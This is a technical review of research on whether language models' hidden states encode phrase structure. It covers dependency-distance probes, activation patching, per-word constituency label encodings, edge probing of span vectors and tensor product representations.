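The argument requires the two words to be equally far apart in the trees the probe learned from. Chen and Chin take "him" to be the subject of "eat", one link away, in all three questions, but the treebank's own rules differ. Universal Dependencies' guideline page *xcomp* analyses "We expect them to change their minds" with "them" as the object of "expect" and "change" as a second dependent of "expect". An older page for English, *Specific constructions*, treats "let you get a pet" the same way. In both cases the pronoun and the lower verb are two links apart, connected through the higher verb. The pronoun is the subject of the lower verb, one link away, only in a finite clause.

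Such structures are common in the training data. In a public discussion of the treebank's annotation, *iobj/obj (with ccomp and xcomp) consistency in matrix verb annotations*, tzshi (2018) counted 903 cases of a verb with both an object and a complement of this type.

Chen and Chin anticipated the objection, noting that "him" may attach to the higher verb on some analyses. They reply that only equal distances matter, and they checked for these by parsing all 3,000 questions. In the parser's output, the distance between subject and verb was unchanged in 98.8% of the sets. But they used spaCy's *en_core_web_trf*, which was trained on the OntoNotes corpus converted to a scheme other than Universal Dependencies. Chen and Chin state that the two schemes agree on the links that matter here, but the guidelines contradict this. Explosion, the company behind spaCy, also offers a parser trained on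 the English Web Treebank, which would be the natural choice.

The next table compares the distances that Chen and Chin assume with those that follow from the guidelines. The last row gives the distances that would result if the probe wrongly linked "what" to the higher verb.

| Pair and analysis | see him eat | expect him to eat | think he ate |
|---|---|---|---|
| him/he – eat/ate, as assumed | 1 | 1 | 1 |
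| him/he – eat/ate, by the guidelines | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| what – him/he, as assumed | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| what – him/he, by the guidelines | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| what – him/he, with "what" linked to the higher verb | 2 | 2 | 3 |

Under the guidelines' analysis, a probe that had simply learned its training target would put "he" and "ate" closer together than "him" and "eat", which is the finite effect. The infinitival effect could come from the intervening "to", since Diego-Simón and colleagues found that a few extra words between a subject and its verb strongly affect a probe. The control with "expect" doesn't rule out these explanations, because the distance there is also 1 in the finite case and 2 in the infinitival case. The observed shifts are far smaller than a whole link, but these probes are not very accurate, and their UUAS peaks between 0.56 and 0.67 depending on the model. Neither account explains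 why the finite effect disappeared with "expect" in four models.

The guidelines explain the other pair less directly. Under them, "what" and "he" should be closer in the finite question, but all 13 models put them farther apart. A common parsing error would explain this. If the probe links "what" to the higher verb, as though the question began "What did she think", the finite distance becomes the longest and the other two stay equal. This matches the strong finite effect and the weak infinitival one. No one has tested this, but such errors are likely. Kennedy's probe failed to link "what" to the lowest verb in more than three quarters of similar questions, and Chen and Chin did not remove misparses. The spanning trees from Chen and Chin's probes would show how often the error occurs.

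The models' architecture limits what this pair can show anyway. All 13 models read from left to right, so "what", as the first word, has the same hidden state in every question. Any difference in its distance to "him" or "he" must therefore come from the pronoun's vector. At the pronoun, the model has read the higher verb but not the lower verb from which "what" has supposedly moved. The pronoun's case could also matter, because "he" signals a finite clause and "him" does not. Three of the seven lower subjects, such as "the student", have the same form in either grammatical case, so comparing them with the pronouns would be an easy way to test this.

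### Swapping the verb inside the model

Case, agreement and the extra "to" all differ between the questions themselves. To remove these differences, Chen and Chin used activation patching, which replaces a hidden state with one from another input to see what changes downstream. It has four steps:

1. Run the model on a source sentence, such as "What did she think he ate?", and save the hidden state of "think" at an early layer.
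2. Run the model on a target sentence, such as "What did she expect him to eat?"
3. At the same layer, overwrite the hidden state of "expect" with the saved one and let the later layers continue from there.
4. Compare the result with a normal run on the target sentence.

Researchers often use the method to see whether a model's output changes. Chen and Chin instead applied the probes to the later layers and looked for changes in distance. The input contains "him to eat" in both runs, so the words, their order and the pronoun's case stay the same.

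If the clause type matters, patching a verb from a finite question into an infinitival one should move "what" and "him" apart and bring "him" and "eat" together. The reverse swap should have the opposite effect. All four shifts went in the predicted direction in 8 of the 13 models, and in 11 models at least one of the two swaps moved both distances as predicted. The shifts were typically between 0.2 and 0.6. Swapping verbs of the same class, such as "think" and "believe", had a much smaller effect in most models, so a change of verb alone doesn't explain the result.

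In two of the exceptions, Gemma-3-1B and Qwen2.5-7B, the distance between "what" and the subject changed in the wrong direction in both swaps. In three other models, the distance between subject and verb increased when it should have decreased. Chen and Chin have no principled explanation for why these models differ. They also scored each model by its largest significant shift within a band of three layers, which they chose where the original effect was strongest, so the count of eight doesn't mean that the effect holds throughout those models.

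The patch shows that the higher verb changes how the model represents the words after it, which a comparison of different sentences could not establish, but it does not show that a phase is the cause. The effect is strongest when the patch is at the first layer, where a hidden state still mostly encodes the word itself. The swap is therefore close to giving the model the sentence "What did she think him to eat?" Since "think" rarely takes an object and an infinitive, the model may now represent "him" as the subject of "eat" instead of the object of the higher verb. According to the table above, that change would bring "him" and "eat" together. If the probe also links "what" to the higher verb, the same change would move "what" and "him" apart. An account based only on links between words therefore predicts the same two opposite shifts as phase-internal cohesion.

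The experiment also does not test whether the model's choice of words depends on any of this, a question Chen and Chin explicitly leave open.

### Do the three studies agree?

They might, although the results seem to conflict. A larger clause lengthens distances in both of Kennedy's studies but shortens one in Chen and Chin's. A single rule could cover both effects: a larger clause moves the words inside it closer together and farther from the words outside. "What" and "they" are outside the lower clause, while "he" and "ate" are both inside.

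The second half of this rule fails on Kennedy's baseline. "Annoy" and "him" share a CP after "wanted" but not after "seemed". If sharing a CP made words closer, these two would be closer after "wanted", but their average distance is 1.50 in both cases. Defenders of phase-internal cohesion could answer that a verb and its object are already so close that a CP adds nothing, or that the effect appears only in finite clauses, but either answer would add an assumption.

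A second conflict appears in Chen and Chin's data. Their infinitival questions mix "expect" with "want", "allow" and "need". In the analysis they adopt, "him" is inside the lower clause after "expect", but in the higher clause after the other three verbs, with a silent subject in the lower clause. A measure of phrase structure ought to separate these cases, yet the infinitival effect averages 0.17 across the models for "expect" and 0.18 for the other verbs. Chen and Chin cite this similarity as a reason to pool the verbs. But a probe that followed Universal Dependencies would also produce similar effects, because Universal Dependencies gives both groups the same unlabelled tree. The comparison is only suggestive, since the first group contains a single verb.

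Kennedy's contrast between "seemed" and "wanted" is the most secure finding, because the sentences are closely matched and the probe's training trees are the same for both. It supports the claim that hidden states distinguish constructions that share a dependency tree. The evidence for phases, and for distances that grow step by step with clause size, is much weaker.

### From a difference to a tree

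Even a flawless result of this kind would not amount to recovering a phrase-structure tree, as Kennedy acknowledges. The probes assign 2.04 to "they" and "annoy" after "wanted", but that number alone does not indicate a CP. It is informative only when compared with the 1.82 for a matched sentence with "seemed", and a researcher must already know the generative analysis to choose the match. The difference of 0.22 also cannot be converted into a number of edges. It could reflect one extra node, several, or a weaker association between the two words.

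Rebuilding a tree requires comparing different pairs of words in the same sentence. The four-point condition, for instance, finds a hidden node by comparing sums of distances. In a dependency-trained probe, any contribution from phrases is mixed with the dependency distance, the number of words in between and the typical length of each grammatical relation. These three factors vary from pair to pair, often by more than 0.22, so they would hide the phrase contribution in the sums. Matching sentences cancels them out, which lets the design detect a small effect, but this works for only one pair of words at a time.

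A version of this design could test bracketing directly. "Intentionally knocked twice" has one dependency tree but two phrase structures, and an earlier sentence could make clear which reading is meant. If the probe responds to phrases, it should place "knocked" closer to "twice" when someone intended to knock two times, and closer to "intentionally" when someone knocked intentionally on two occasions. The phrase and its dependency tree would be identical in both cases, so the objections about finiteness, case and verb choice would not apply.

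## Can phrases and their categories be read from pairs of words?

A classifier can distinguish phrase categories such as NP and VP, which distances between words can't. Given the hidden states of two words, it predicts the category of their lowest common ancestor (LCA), the smallest phrase that contains both. In "Cats chase mice daily", the correct category is VP for "chase" and "mice" and S for "Cats" and "chase". If a probe also predicts how deep that phrase lies in the tree, its predictions for neighbouring words are almost enough to rebuild the whole labelled tree.

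### Writing a tree as labels on words

Gómez-Rodríguez and Vilares (2018), in *Constituent Parsing as Sequence Labeling*, devised this encoding as a fast way to parse, and Vilares, Strzyz and colleagues (2020), in *Parsing as Pretraining*, turned it into a probe. Each word gets a label with three parts:

- the number of phrases that contain both this word and the next one, written as the change from the previous word's number
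- the category of the smallest of those phrases
- the category of any phrase that consists of this word alone

For the flat tree `[S [NP Cats] [VP chase [NP mice] daily]]`, the labels are:

| Word | Phrases shared with the next word | Change | Smallest shared phrase | Single-word phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats | 1 (S) | +1 | S | NP |
| chase | 2 (S, VP) | +1 | VP | none |
| mice | 2 (S, VP) | 0 | VP | NP |
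| daily | – | – | – | none |

A positive change opens that many brackets before the word, a negative change closes that many after it, and any brackets still open close at the end of the sentence. So +1, +1, 0 gives (Cats (chase mice daily)). "Cats" and "chase" share only the outer bracket, so it takes their label, S. The inner bracket takes the label for "chase" and "mice", VP. Adding the two single-word NPs completes the tree.

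The tree that attaches the subject last, (Cats ((chase mice) daily)), has the changes +1, +2, −1. The tree that attaches the adverb last, ((Cats (chase mice)) daily), has +2, +1, −2. So the labels distinguish constituency trees that share a dependency tree.

Gómez-Rodríguez and Vilares proved that two different trees never get the same labels if every phrase has at least two branches. Such a phrase is the lowest common ancestor (LCA) of two neighbouring words, the last word of its first branch and the first word of its second, so its category appears in at least one label. An NP that contains only "Cats" is not the LCA of any two words, so single-word phrases need their own part of the label. When a larger phrase is the only branch of another, such as a VP that is the only branch of an S, the encoding merges their categories into one.

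Predicted labels can contradict each other. A probe might label the inner bracket a VP at "chase" and an NP at "mice". The decoder then keeps the first label and deletes any bracket left without one. Every set of predictions therefore yields some tree, as with a minimum spanning tree.

Vilares and colleagues froze the language model's weights and used one linear layer to predict each label from a single word's vector. On the Penn Treebank, BERT reached a labelled F1 of 78.2 and ELMo reached 69.7, compared with 41.4 for the best context-independent vectors and 32.9 for random vectors.

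### Which phrase joins two words?

Arps and colleagues extended the task from neighbouring words to any two words in a sentence. Their linear classifier chose among 28 Penn Treebank categories. They also paired each word with itself, in which case the answer is the smallest phrase containing that word. For most pairs, the smallest phrase containing both words is high in the tree, usually an S, so they sampled the 100,000 training pairs to make rare categories appear more often.

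With hidden states from all layers of RoBERTa, the classifier reached 84.4% accuracy and a selectivity of 59.9 points. The published version of the paper, which dropped the sampling and used a much larger test set, reports 82.8% accuracy and a selectivity of 58.3 points. The table compares ways of feeding the words to the classifier. The last column gives accuracy on the control task with random labels.

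| Input | Accuracy (%) | Control task (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Both vectors, side by side | 84.4 | 24.5 |
| For each coordinate, the value farther from zero | 69.3 | 26.6 |
| Left word only | 66.5 | – |
| Average of both vectors | 63.9 | 27.0 |
| Both vectors, from a BERT with random layers | 57.9 | – |
| Right word only | 40.8 | – |

The left word alone does surprisingly well because English trees tend to branch to the right. In the example sentence, "Cats" meets every later word at the S, and "chase" and "mice" meet every later word at the VP, so the left word is enough to determine the answer. The right word is not, since "daily" meets "Cats" at the S but "chase" at the VP. An accuracy of 40.8% is barely above the roughly 39% achieved by always answering S.

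Averaging the two vectors is worse than throwing one of them away. Arps and colleagues point out that large positive and negative values cancel in an average. The order of the words is lost as well. With the vectors side by side, the classifier computes its scores as

$$W_1 h_i + W_2 h_j + b$$

and an average forces $W_1$ and $W_2$ to be equal, so "chase" followed by "Cats" would look the same as "Cats" followed by "chase". Putting the vectors side by side doubles the number of weights, but accuracy on the control task did not rise, so extra capacity to memorise doesn't explain the improvement.

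The formula only adds the two words' scores, so "chase" contributes the same amount to the score for VP whatever the other word is. In the idealised layout where words in a phrase share a component, the depth of the LCA is a dot product, which this classifier can't compute because it never multiplies one vector by the other. Its success must therefore come from what each vector already contains about its own word's place in the sentence.

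Some of that information may have little to do with syntax. The classifiers were more accurate on words that were farther apart, which usually meet at an S, and they used position information in the input vectors to identify such pairs. Accuracy also varied by category. Based on the published confusion counts for seven common categories, the probe correctly labelled 93% of S nodes but only 60% of adjective phrases, which it often mislabelled as NPs or VPs.

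### Phrase boundaries and whole trees

In a second task, the classifier predicted whether each word begins, continues or ends the smallest phrase around it, or forms a phrase by itself. In the example, "chase" begins a phrase, "daily" ends one, and "Cats" and "mice" are phrases by themselves. RoBERTa scored 95.9%, or 90.7% when the classifier also had to predict the phrase's category, including fine distinctions such as whether an NP is a subject. Its lead over the model with random layers grew from 27 points without categories to 39 points with them. Predicting categories therefore seems to depend more on what the layers learned in training than predicting boundaries does.

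To recover whole trees, Arps and colleagues trained one linear classifier for each of the three parts of the label. Each classifier took as input the vectors of two neighbouring words from every third layer. These probes reached a labelled F1 of 82.6 on RoBERTa and 51.4 on random layers. XLNet and the smaller DistilBERT came close to BERT's 80.4. BERT's score is only 2.2 points higher than what Vilares and colleagues had obtained from one word's vector in the last layer. In a bidirectional model, the current word's hidden state apparently already contains most of the information the probe needs about the next word.

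### Trees from nonsense

Arps and colleagues also replaced a third or two thirds of the words with others that occur in the same dependency context. One sentence became "Mr. Vinken is growth without Elsevier Hills, each Dutch publishing group." The results are for RoBERTa.

| Words replaced in training | Words replaced in testing | LCA accuracy, first version (%) | LCA accuracy, published version (%) | Tree F1 |
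|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | 84.4 | 82.8 | 82.6 |
| a third | none | 81.0 | 81.1 | 80.9 |
| a third | a third | 78.9 | 79.7 | 77.8 |
| two thirds | none | 78.6 | 79.3 | 78.3 |
| two thirds | two thirds | 73.7 | 77.4 | 72.8 |

The fourth row is the most useful because a probe trained on mostly nonsensical text still rebuilt the trees of ordinary sentences with an F1 of 78.3, so it must have learned something that holds across very different meanings. Even when training and testing both used the heavily altered text, RoBERTa scored 28 points higher than the random layers.

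The losses are harder to interpret, because they could mean that the probe partly relies on meaning or that some of the altered sentences are ungrammatical and no longer have the tree the probe is supposed to find. In their later work on dependency treebanks, Arps and colleagues concede that the 2022 sentences are more likely to be ungrammatical, because the replacements were not limited to content words. The gap between real and altered text also shrank as they increased the training data from 10,000 to 38,000 sentences. This eases the concern that the probe relies on meaning, but it also shows that some of the performance depends on how much the probe learns from the treebank.

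They also report that probes trained on real and altered text rely on different neurons, and suggest that some neurons specialise in syntax and others in meaning. The evidence for this is weak. Of the top 10% of neurons for real text, 20.7% were also in the top 10% for the most altered text, compared with 10% expected by chance. On the boundary task, the lowest-ranked neurons worked nearly as well as the highest-ranked, so the ranking may not mean much.

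### Different models, different trees

The four models have similar scores, but their trees differ. When Arps and colleagues scored RoBERTa's trees against XLNet's, the F1 was 81.8, about as low as either model's score against the treebank. The closest pair, BERT and DistilBERT, had an F1 of 83.2. Training the RoBERTa probe twice gave trees that matched with an F1 of 96.3, so chance in training explains little of the disagreement.

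The experiment supports the claim that a linear map can read different parts of the tree from different models. This is weaker than Arps and colleagues' conclusion that the models make different syntactic generalisations. RoBERTa and XLNet might both distinguish two phrases, even if only one model encodes the distinction in a form that a linear map can extract.

### Other languages and both kinds of grammar

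Muñoz-Ortiz, Vilares and Gómez-Rodríguez (2023), in *Assessment of Pre-Trained Models Across Languages and Grammars*, applied the same approach to phrase-structure treebanks in 10 languages and dependency treebanks in 13. A dependency tree can also be written as one label per word. The simplest method records the position of each word's head relative to the word, so "Cats" gets +1 because its head is one word to the right, "mice" gets −1 and "daily" gets −2. Their main results use a variant that marks the ends of each link with brackets.

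They trained a linear layer on models with their normal weights and with random weights, and trained whole models as a rough upper limit. The dependency score is the share of words with the right head and the right type of link. CANINE takes characters as input instead of word pieces, and the table shows the better of its two versions.

| Model | Phrase structure: random / normal / fully trained | Dependencies: random / normal / fully trained |
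|---|---|---|
| Multilingual BERT | 28.2 / 60.1 / 85.8 | 18.0 / 34.9 / 57.5 |
| XLM-RoBERTa | 27.8 / 49.6 / 86.8 | 17.4 / 25.8 / 55.1 |
| CANINE | 27.2 / 33.7 / 69.0 | 19.2 / 21.1 / 34.4 |

The raw scores can't be compared across the two grammars, because they count different things and the languages mostly differ. Muñoz-Ortiz and colleagues therefore looked at the share of the random model's errors that the normal weights remove:

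$$\text{error reduction} = \frac{\text{score with normal weights} - \text{score with random weights}}{100 - \text{score with random weights}}$$

For multilingual BERT, their scores imply an average reduction of 45% for phrase structure. The reduction for dependencies is about 33%, counting only the seven languages in the model's training data. This looks like an advantage for phrase structure, which Vilares and colleagues had thought plausible. They reasoned that guessing a masked word involves phrases more directly than dependencies, as when an adjective is missing between a determiner and a noun.

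But only Basque and Chinese have results for both phrase structure and dependencies. In Chinese, the reductions are 48% for phrase structure and 35% for dependencies, though the phrase-structure treebank is ten times larger. In Basque, where the treebanks are of similar size, the reductions are 36% and 34%, and the dependency figure drops to 26% if the labels record head positions instead of brackets. We can learn little about the model from a difference that depends this much on the encoding, and Muñoz-Ortiz and colleagues reasonably conclude that there is no clear evidence for either grammar.

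Their results are also a reason not to treat a linear probe's score as a measure of how good a model is at syntax. XLM-RoBERTa scored more than 10 points below multilingual BERT on phrase structure when its weights were fixed, but slightly above it after full training.

### Models that read from left to right

All the models tested with these labels so far can use the whole sentence. The encoding is a problem for a decoder, the left-to-right type behind most chatbots, because each label depends on the next word. After "Cats", the next word could be "chase", making the shared phrase an S, or "and", as in "Cats and dogs", making it an NP. Giving the probe both words' vectors, as Arps and colleagues did, would solve this, but it would not help when later words add brackets. For example, the change at "chase" is +1 in (Cats (chase mice)) but +2 in the subject-last tree once "daily" follows.

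Ezquerro, Gómez-Rodríguez and Vilares (2024), in *From Partial to Strictly Incremental Constituent Parsing*, measured how much accuracy parsing loses when the model reads only from left to right. They predicted the labels with mGPT, a multilingual decoder, delaying each prediction by up to two words, and compared the results with those from the bidirectional XLM-RoBERTa.

| Later words available | English F1 | Average F1, nine languages |
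|---|---|---|
| none | 57.4 | 65.7 |
| one | 82.3 | 81.3 |
| two | 86.1 | 83.6 |
| whole sentence (XLM-RoBERTa) | 93.1 | 91.1 |

In English, one extra word recovers 25 of the 36 missing points, about what we would expect from the design of the labels. *On the Challenges of Fully Incremental Neural Dependency Parsing* (2023) describes the same difficulty for dependency labels that refer to later words, and also addresses it by joining the next words' vectors to the current word's vector.

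However, these are trained parsers. Ezquerro and colleagues adjusted mGPT's weights, so the scores measure how well a decoder can learn to parse from labelled trees, not what its hidden states contained before that training.

Nobody appears to have repeated the experiments of Arps and colleagues on the decoders of 2025 and 2026. Recent work still uses the encoding, for instance *Bringing Emerging Architectures to Sequence Labeling in NLP* (2025), but for parsing. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* covers 13 decoders but measures distances, so it can't recover categories. The gap fits a wider pattern described in *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026), which reviewed 337 studies of syntax in transformers and found that BERT and its variants account for 58% of the results, and that probing has declined in recent years. A replication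 would require few resources, and the two-vector version of the probe would suit decoders well.

### Is the probe just a parser?

The main objection is that the probe learns phrase structure from the treebank. It trains on tens of thousands of labelled trees, which supply the names NP and VP. When Vilares and colleagues put a two-layer recurrent network between the word vectors and the labels, random vectors reached an F1 of 80.7, even though they contain no syntax. BERT reached only 78.2 with a linear layer. An F1 of 80 therefore can't be interpreted without knowing what kind of probe produced it.

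The objection is much weaker for a linear probe. The same random vectors scored 32.9 under a linear layer, 45 points below BERT. Arps and colleagues use a stricter baseline that randomises only the model's layers. It still trails BERT and RoBERTa by about 30 points, although its linear layer was trained on the same trees.

The selectivity of 59.9 is weaker evidence than it seems. It rules out memorising pairs of words, but the probe could still score well by learning general rules, such as that a verb and a word after it usually meet in a VP. Random labels contain no rules to learn, so comparing against them doesn't rule this out. The probe would only need to read parts of speech from the hidden states and learn from the treebank which phrases go with them. The random layers rule this out only in part, because the part of speech of a word like "walk" depends on its context, which random layers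 have not learned to use. A better test would give the same classifier the two words' correct parts of speech and the distance between them, with no hidden states. Any improvement on that score from using RoBERTa's hidden states would be better evidence that they encode phrase structure.

If the probe did most of the learning, we might also expect its advantage over a probe on random weights to grow with the size of the treebank. Muñoz-Ortiz and colleagues found no such growth. For multilingual BERT, the error reduction was 37% in Swedish, with 5,000 sentences, and 33% in German, with more than 40,000. This is at best modest evidence that the probe did not do most of the learning, since the languages differ and more data also helps the probe on random weights.

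Graichen and colleagues raise a broader doubt about probing. Of the 147 probing studies whose outcomes they checked, 85% recovered the syntactic information they tested for, and the success rate hardly varied between phenomena. When models are tested on their output, they do better on agreement than on phenomena that also involve meaning. If probes succeed about equally on phenomena that models handle well and badly, their success can't be a reliable guide to how well a model has learned a phenomenon.

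I think the probe learns from the treebank which groups to recognise and what to call them, and a weighted sum is enough to do this because of the distinctions the language model makes between words in context.

### A category with no location

The probe predicts a phrase's category from the vectors of two words, so it doesn't need a vector for the phrase itself. In "Cats chase mice daily", it should predict VP separately for "chase" and "mice", for "mice" and "daily", and for "chase" and "daily". An accurate probe will give the same label for all three pairs, but the method doesn't show that the three predictions depend on a single internal state.

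The classifier's weights for VP define a direction in the space of paired vectors. That direction is the same for every VP, so it can represent only the category, not an individual phrase. In the subject-last tree, "chase mice" and "chase mice daily" are both VPs, and the LCA classifier gives both the same label. Only the depth labels, which come from a separate classifier, distinguish them.

On the boundary task, Arps and colleagues needed only 20 to 30% of the neurons to match the accuracy of the full set, and it made little difference which ones they chose. The information is spread so widely that the probe's success doesn't show where in the model a phrase might be represented. Arps and colleagues also say they make no claim about whether the categories matter for the models' predictions.

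## Can a whole phrase be given a vector of its own?

A researcher can build a vector for a phrase from the hidden states of its words, or look for a single token whose hidden state already represents the whole phrase. Word-pair classifiers don't use a phrase vector.

### Where could the phrase be?

Each method makes an assumption about where the model keeps information about a phrase. The table uses "chase mice daily" as the phrase.

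| Method | Resulting vector | Where the information would have to be |
|---|---|---|
| Average | the mean of the three hidden states | spread over all the words |
| Maximum | the highest of the three values for each coordinate | in whichever word has the strongest value |
| Learned pooling | a weighted average, with weights the probe learns | in a few words that the probe can pick out |
| End points | "chase" and "daily" side by side | at the edges of the phrase |
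| Head | "chase" | in the word that organises the phrase |
| Last word | "daily" | where a left-to-right model finishes reading the phrase |
| Full stop | the full stop's hidden state | after the phrase, and only for whole sentences |

Averaging would suit the idealised layout in which the words of a phrase share a component. There, "chase" was $p + q + b$, "mice" was $p + q + c$ and "daily" was $p + d$, where $p$ was the step to the whole verb phrase and $q$ the step to "chase mice". The average is

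$$p + \tfrac{2}{3}q + \tfrac{1}{3}(b + c + d)$$

The phrase's own component, $p$, keeps its full strength, while the part that belongs to each word shrinks to a third.

If we take a phrase's vector from a single token, such as its head or last word, several phrases can share the same token. "Chase" is the head of "chase mice", "chase mice daily" and the whole sentence, and "daily" is the last word of both the verb phrase and the sentence. A single hidden state would have to represent several phrases and keep them distinct.

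*A Cross-Task Analysis of Text Span Representations* (Toshniwal, Shi and colleagues, 2020) compared six ways to build a span vector, a single vector for a stretch of words. It tested them on eight models from the BERT family and its relatives. The six methods were averages, maxima, learned pooling, end points and two variants of end points. One variant, called "coherent", adds a dot product between parts of the two end vectors, which gives a classifier a measure of how well the ends fit each other.

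On constituents, methods that use only the ends of a phrase did better than those that pool the whole phrase, although max pooling came close. Averaging scored more than 10 F1 points below the best method at labeling a constituent's category. But that gap fell below half a point when Toshniwal and colleagues also trained the language model's weights, so a model can evidently learn to put the information in whichever vectors the pooling method uses.

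The first word of an English phrase often indicates its category, as "the" does for a noun phrase and "into" for a prepositional phrase. Joining the end points keeps that word's vector intact, while averaging dilutes it, so the advantage of joining doesn't establish that BERT stores phrases at their edges. Repeating the comparison on word vectors without context would show how much of the advantage comes from the first word alone.

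### Edge probing

The best-known experiments on span vectors are in *What do you learn from context?* (Tenney, Xia and colleagues, 2019). The method, edge probing, treats each linguistic annotation as a label on one or two spans. For constituents, the probe takes the hidden states of the words inside a known phrase, combines them by learned pooling, and passes the result to a small MLP that predicts the phrase's category. The language model's weights stay fixed. The scores below are F1 on OntoNotes, a large annotated corpus.

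| Model | Word vectors without context | Hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| ELMo | 69.1 | 84.6 |
| GPT (2018, left to right) | 65.1 | 84.6 |
| BERT-base | 68.4 | 86.7 |
| BERT-large | 69.0 | 87.0 |

Context adds 15 to 20 points, one of the larger gains among the tasks tested. GPT does as well as ELMo, even though GPT reads only left to right and ELMo reads in both directions. This makes sense because pooling over the span includes its last word, and GPT has read the whole phrase by then.

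The first column shows how much a probe can get from the words alone. Given the span "chase mice daily", it can predict VP from the verb without using the model's layers. Tenney and colleagues also gave their word-only probe a trainable layer that covers two words to either side, and it then matched ELMo on constituents. They conclude that ELMo carries a good deal of information about constituents, but that most of it is local. The extra layer was trained on the treebank, so its success doesn't show how ELMo reaches its own score. But it does show that a probe can score in the mid-80s without anything like a parse of the sentence.

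### The boundaries come from the researcher

The labelling task contains only real constituents, so it doesn't test whether the probe would mistake a non-constituent such as "cats chase" for a phrase. The probe also does the averaging or pooling itself, after the language model has produced its vectors. It could average the vectors for "cats" and "chase" in the same way, so the existence of a combined vector is not evidence that the model itself represents phrases.

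Toshniwal and colleagues tried to close part of this gap with a second task, constituent detection. They paired each real constituent with a random non-constituent span of the same length, and the probe had to tell them apart. This tests for brackets, but it is much easier than parsing. A 20-word sentence has 190 spans of two or more words, and a binary tree over it contains only 19 of them. Suppose a detector is right 90% of the time on both constituents and other spans. Run over the whole sentence, it would accept about 17 real constituents and about 17 false ones, and some of these brackets would cross.

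### Constituents in impossible languages

A probe for phrase categories should at least detect when a model has learned a language whose rules don't depend on phrases. *Mission: Impossible Language Models* (Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2024) tested this on small GPT-2 models trained from scratch on altered English. In one language, a marker appears at a random point in each sentence and all the words after it are in reverse order. In others, a marker for the verb's number comes four words or four tokens after the verb instead of right next to it. Control languages contain the same markers but keep English word order.

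Kallini and colleagues ran the constituent test as a side experiment. They averaged the hidden states of each phrase's tokens and trained a linear classifier to label the phrase as a noun, verb, adjective, adverb or prepositional phrase. The examples contained equal numbers of each, and an automatic parser supplied the spans and labels. The test used sentences that the alteration leaves unchanged, except in the language that reverses everything, where it used whole sentences in reverse. They expected higher accuracy for the possible languages.

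Differences between the models were minimal and varied during training, with no clear trend. The one exception was the partly reversed language in models without positional encodings, which give a transformer each token's position. In that case, accuracy was significantly lower until about step 2,000 of 3,000.

Their explanation is that the displaced verb markers were too mild a change to disturb the models' representation of phrases. The partial reversal was more disruptive, but models with positional encodings may have been able to recover from it. I find it at least as plausible that the probe was too easy. It received the phrase boundaries, and edge probing suggests that the words inside a phrase reveal much about its label. If so, all the models would score about the same even if only some of them had learned about phrases. The models did differ in the main experiments, where those trained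 on possible languages learned to predict their text more efficiently. A word-only baseline and a detection task would help decide between the two explanations.

### Binding words to positions

Adding or averaging word vectors loses word order. If a sentence's vector were the sum of its word vectors, "cats chase mice" and "mice chase cats" would have the same vector. Tensor product representations, which the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed in 1990, avoid this by splitting a structure into fillers (its contents, such as words) and roles (the positions they occupy, such as subject and object).

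Each filler and each role has a vector. Binding a filler to a role means taking their outer product, a table in which every number of one vector multiplies every number of the other. The representation of the whole is the sum of these tables. Leaving out the verb to keep the example small, let "cats" be (1, 2) and "mice" (3, 1), and let the subject role be (1, 0) and the object role (1, 1). Then "cats" as subject and "mice" as object give

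$$\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}3\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\2&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}3&3\\1&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}4&3\\3&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Swapping the two nouns gives a different table, with rows (4, 1) and (3, 2).

To get the subject back, we multiply the table by an unbinding vector, whose dot product is 1 with the subject role and 0 with the object role. Here that vector is (1, −1), and the result is (4 − 3, 3 − 1) = (1, 2), which is "cats". The vector (0, 1) recovers the object, (3, 1), which is "mice". Recovery is exact as long as no role vector is a weighted sum of the others.

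Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, asked whether the vectors in real models have this form. Their sentences all follow one pattern, as in "the actor will see the chef", with 77 occupations and five verbs. For three language models, they took the final-layer hidden state of the full stop. For three embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector on purpose, they used that vector. They then fitted

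$$h \approx W\,\mathrm{vec}\Big(\sum_i f_i r_i^\top\Big) + b$$

where $f_i$ and $r_i$ are the filler and role vectors, "vec" writes the table out as one long list, and $W$ and $b$ stretch and shift it to match the model's own coordinates. Training adjusts all of these to bring the formula's output close to $h$.

On new sentences, the formula explained 90 to 94% of the variance ($R^2$) in the embedding models and 64 to 74% in the language models. Zhang and McCoy suggest that the language models do worse because nothing in their training requires the full stop's vector to summarise the sentence.

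Unbinding is a linear operation, so a linear probe for the subject, verb or object can be built directly from the fitted formula by undoing $W$, unbinding the role and comparing the result with the known fillers. On EmbeddingGemma and a Qwen3 model, these constructed probes had accuracies above 98%, within two points of probes trained in the usual way. On ModernBERT, the constructed probe for subjects reached 89.6%, compared with 99.3% for the trained one. Constructed probes for subjects and objects use the same vector for "actor", so their success is some evidence that the models represent an actor similarly in both positions. The constructed probes still depend on supervision, because the formula was fitted to about 24,000 sentences with known subjects, verbs and objects.

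The subject is always the second word in these sentences, so the experiment cannot distinguish between them. Every filler is a single word.

### Is the full stop a tree or a list?

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), an overlapping team, used more varied sentences in a related paper, *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*. They argue that the full stop is a natural place for a left-to-right model to gather a sentence, because the complete sentence is first available there. They trained a small network to write out the sentence from the full stop's hidden state alone. It always succeeded on simple subject–verb–object sentences, at every layer they tried in seven models. With more varied sentences, such as those with passives or subordinate clauses, it usually reproduced more than half word for word.

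So a sentence, the largest constituent, has something close to a vector of its own, but that vector's structure looks more like a list than a tree. McCoy and colleagues fitted the formula with two sets of roles. One numbers each word from both ends of the sentence, and the other uses the chain of dependency labels from the word up to the root. The numbered positions fitted much better, so the researchers conclude that the vector at the full stop mainly records word order.

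Grammatical roles, such as "adjective modifying the object", worked better when applied to tokens beyond the full stop. In GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, they were used to approximate the vectors of all the input tokens that varied, at every layer, while the model turned sentences into the passive, the present tense or questions. Each token's vector was assumed to encode that token and all earlier ones. When the approximations replaced the model's own vectors, it did these tasks almost as accurately as before.

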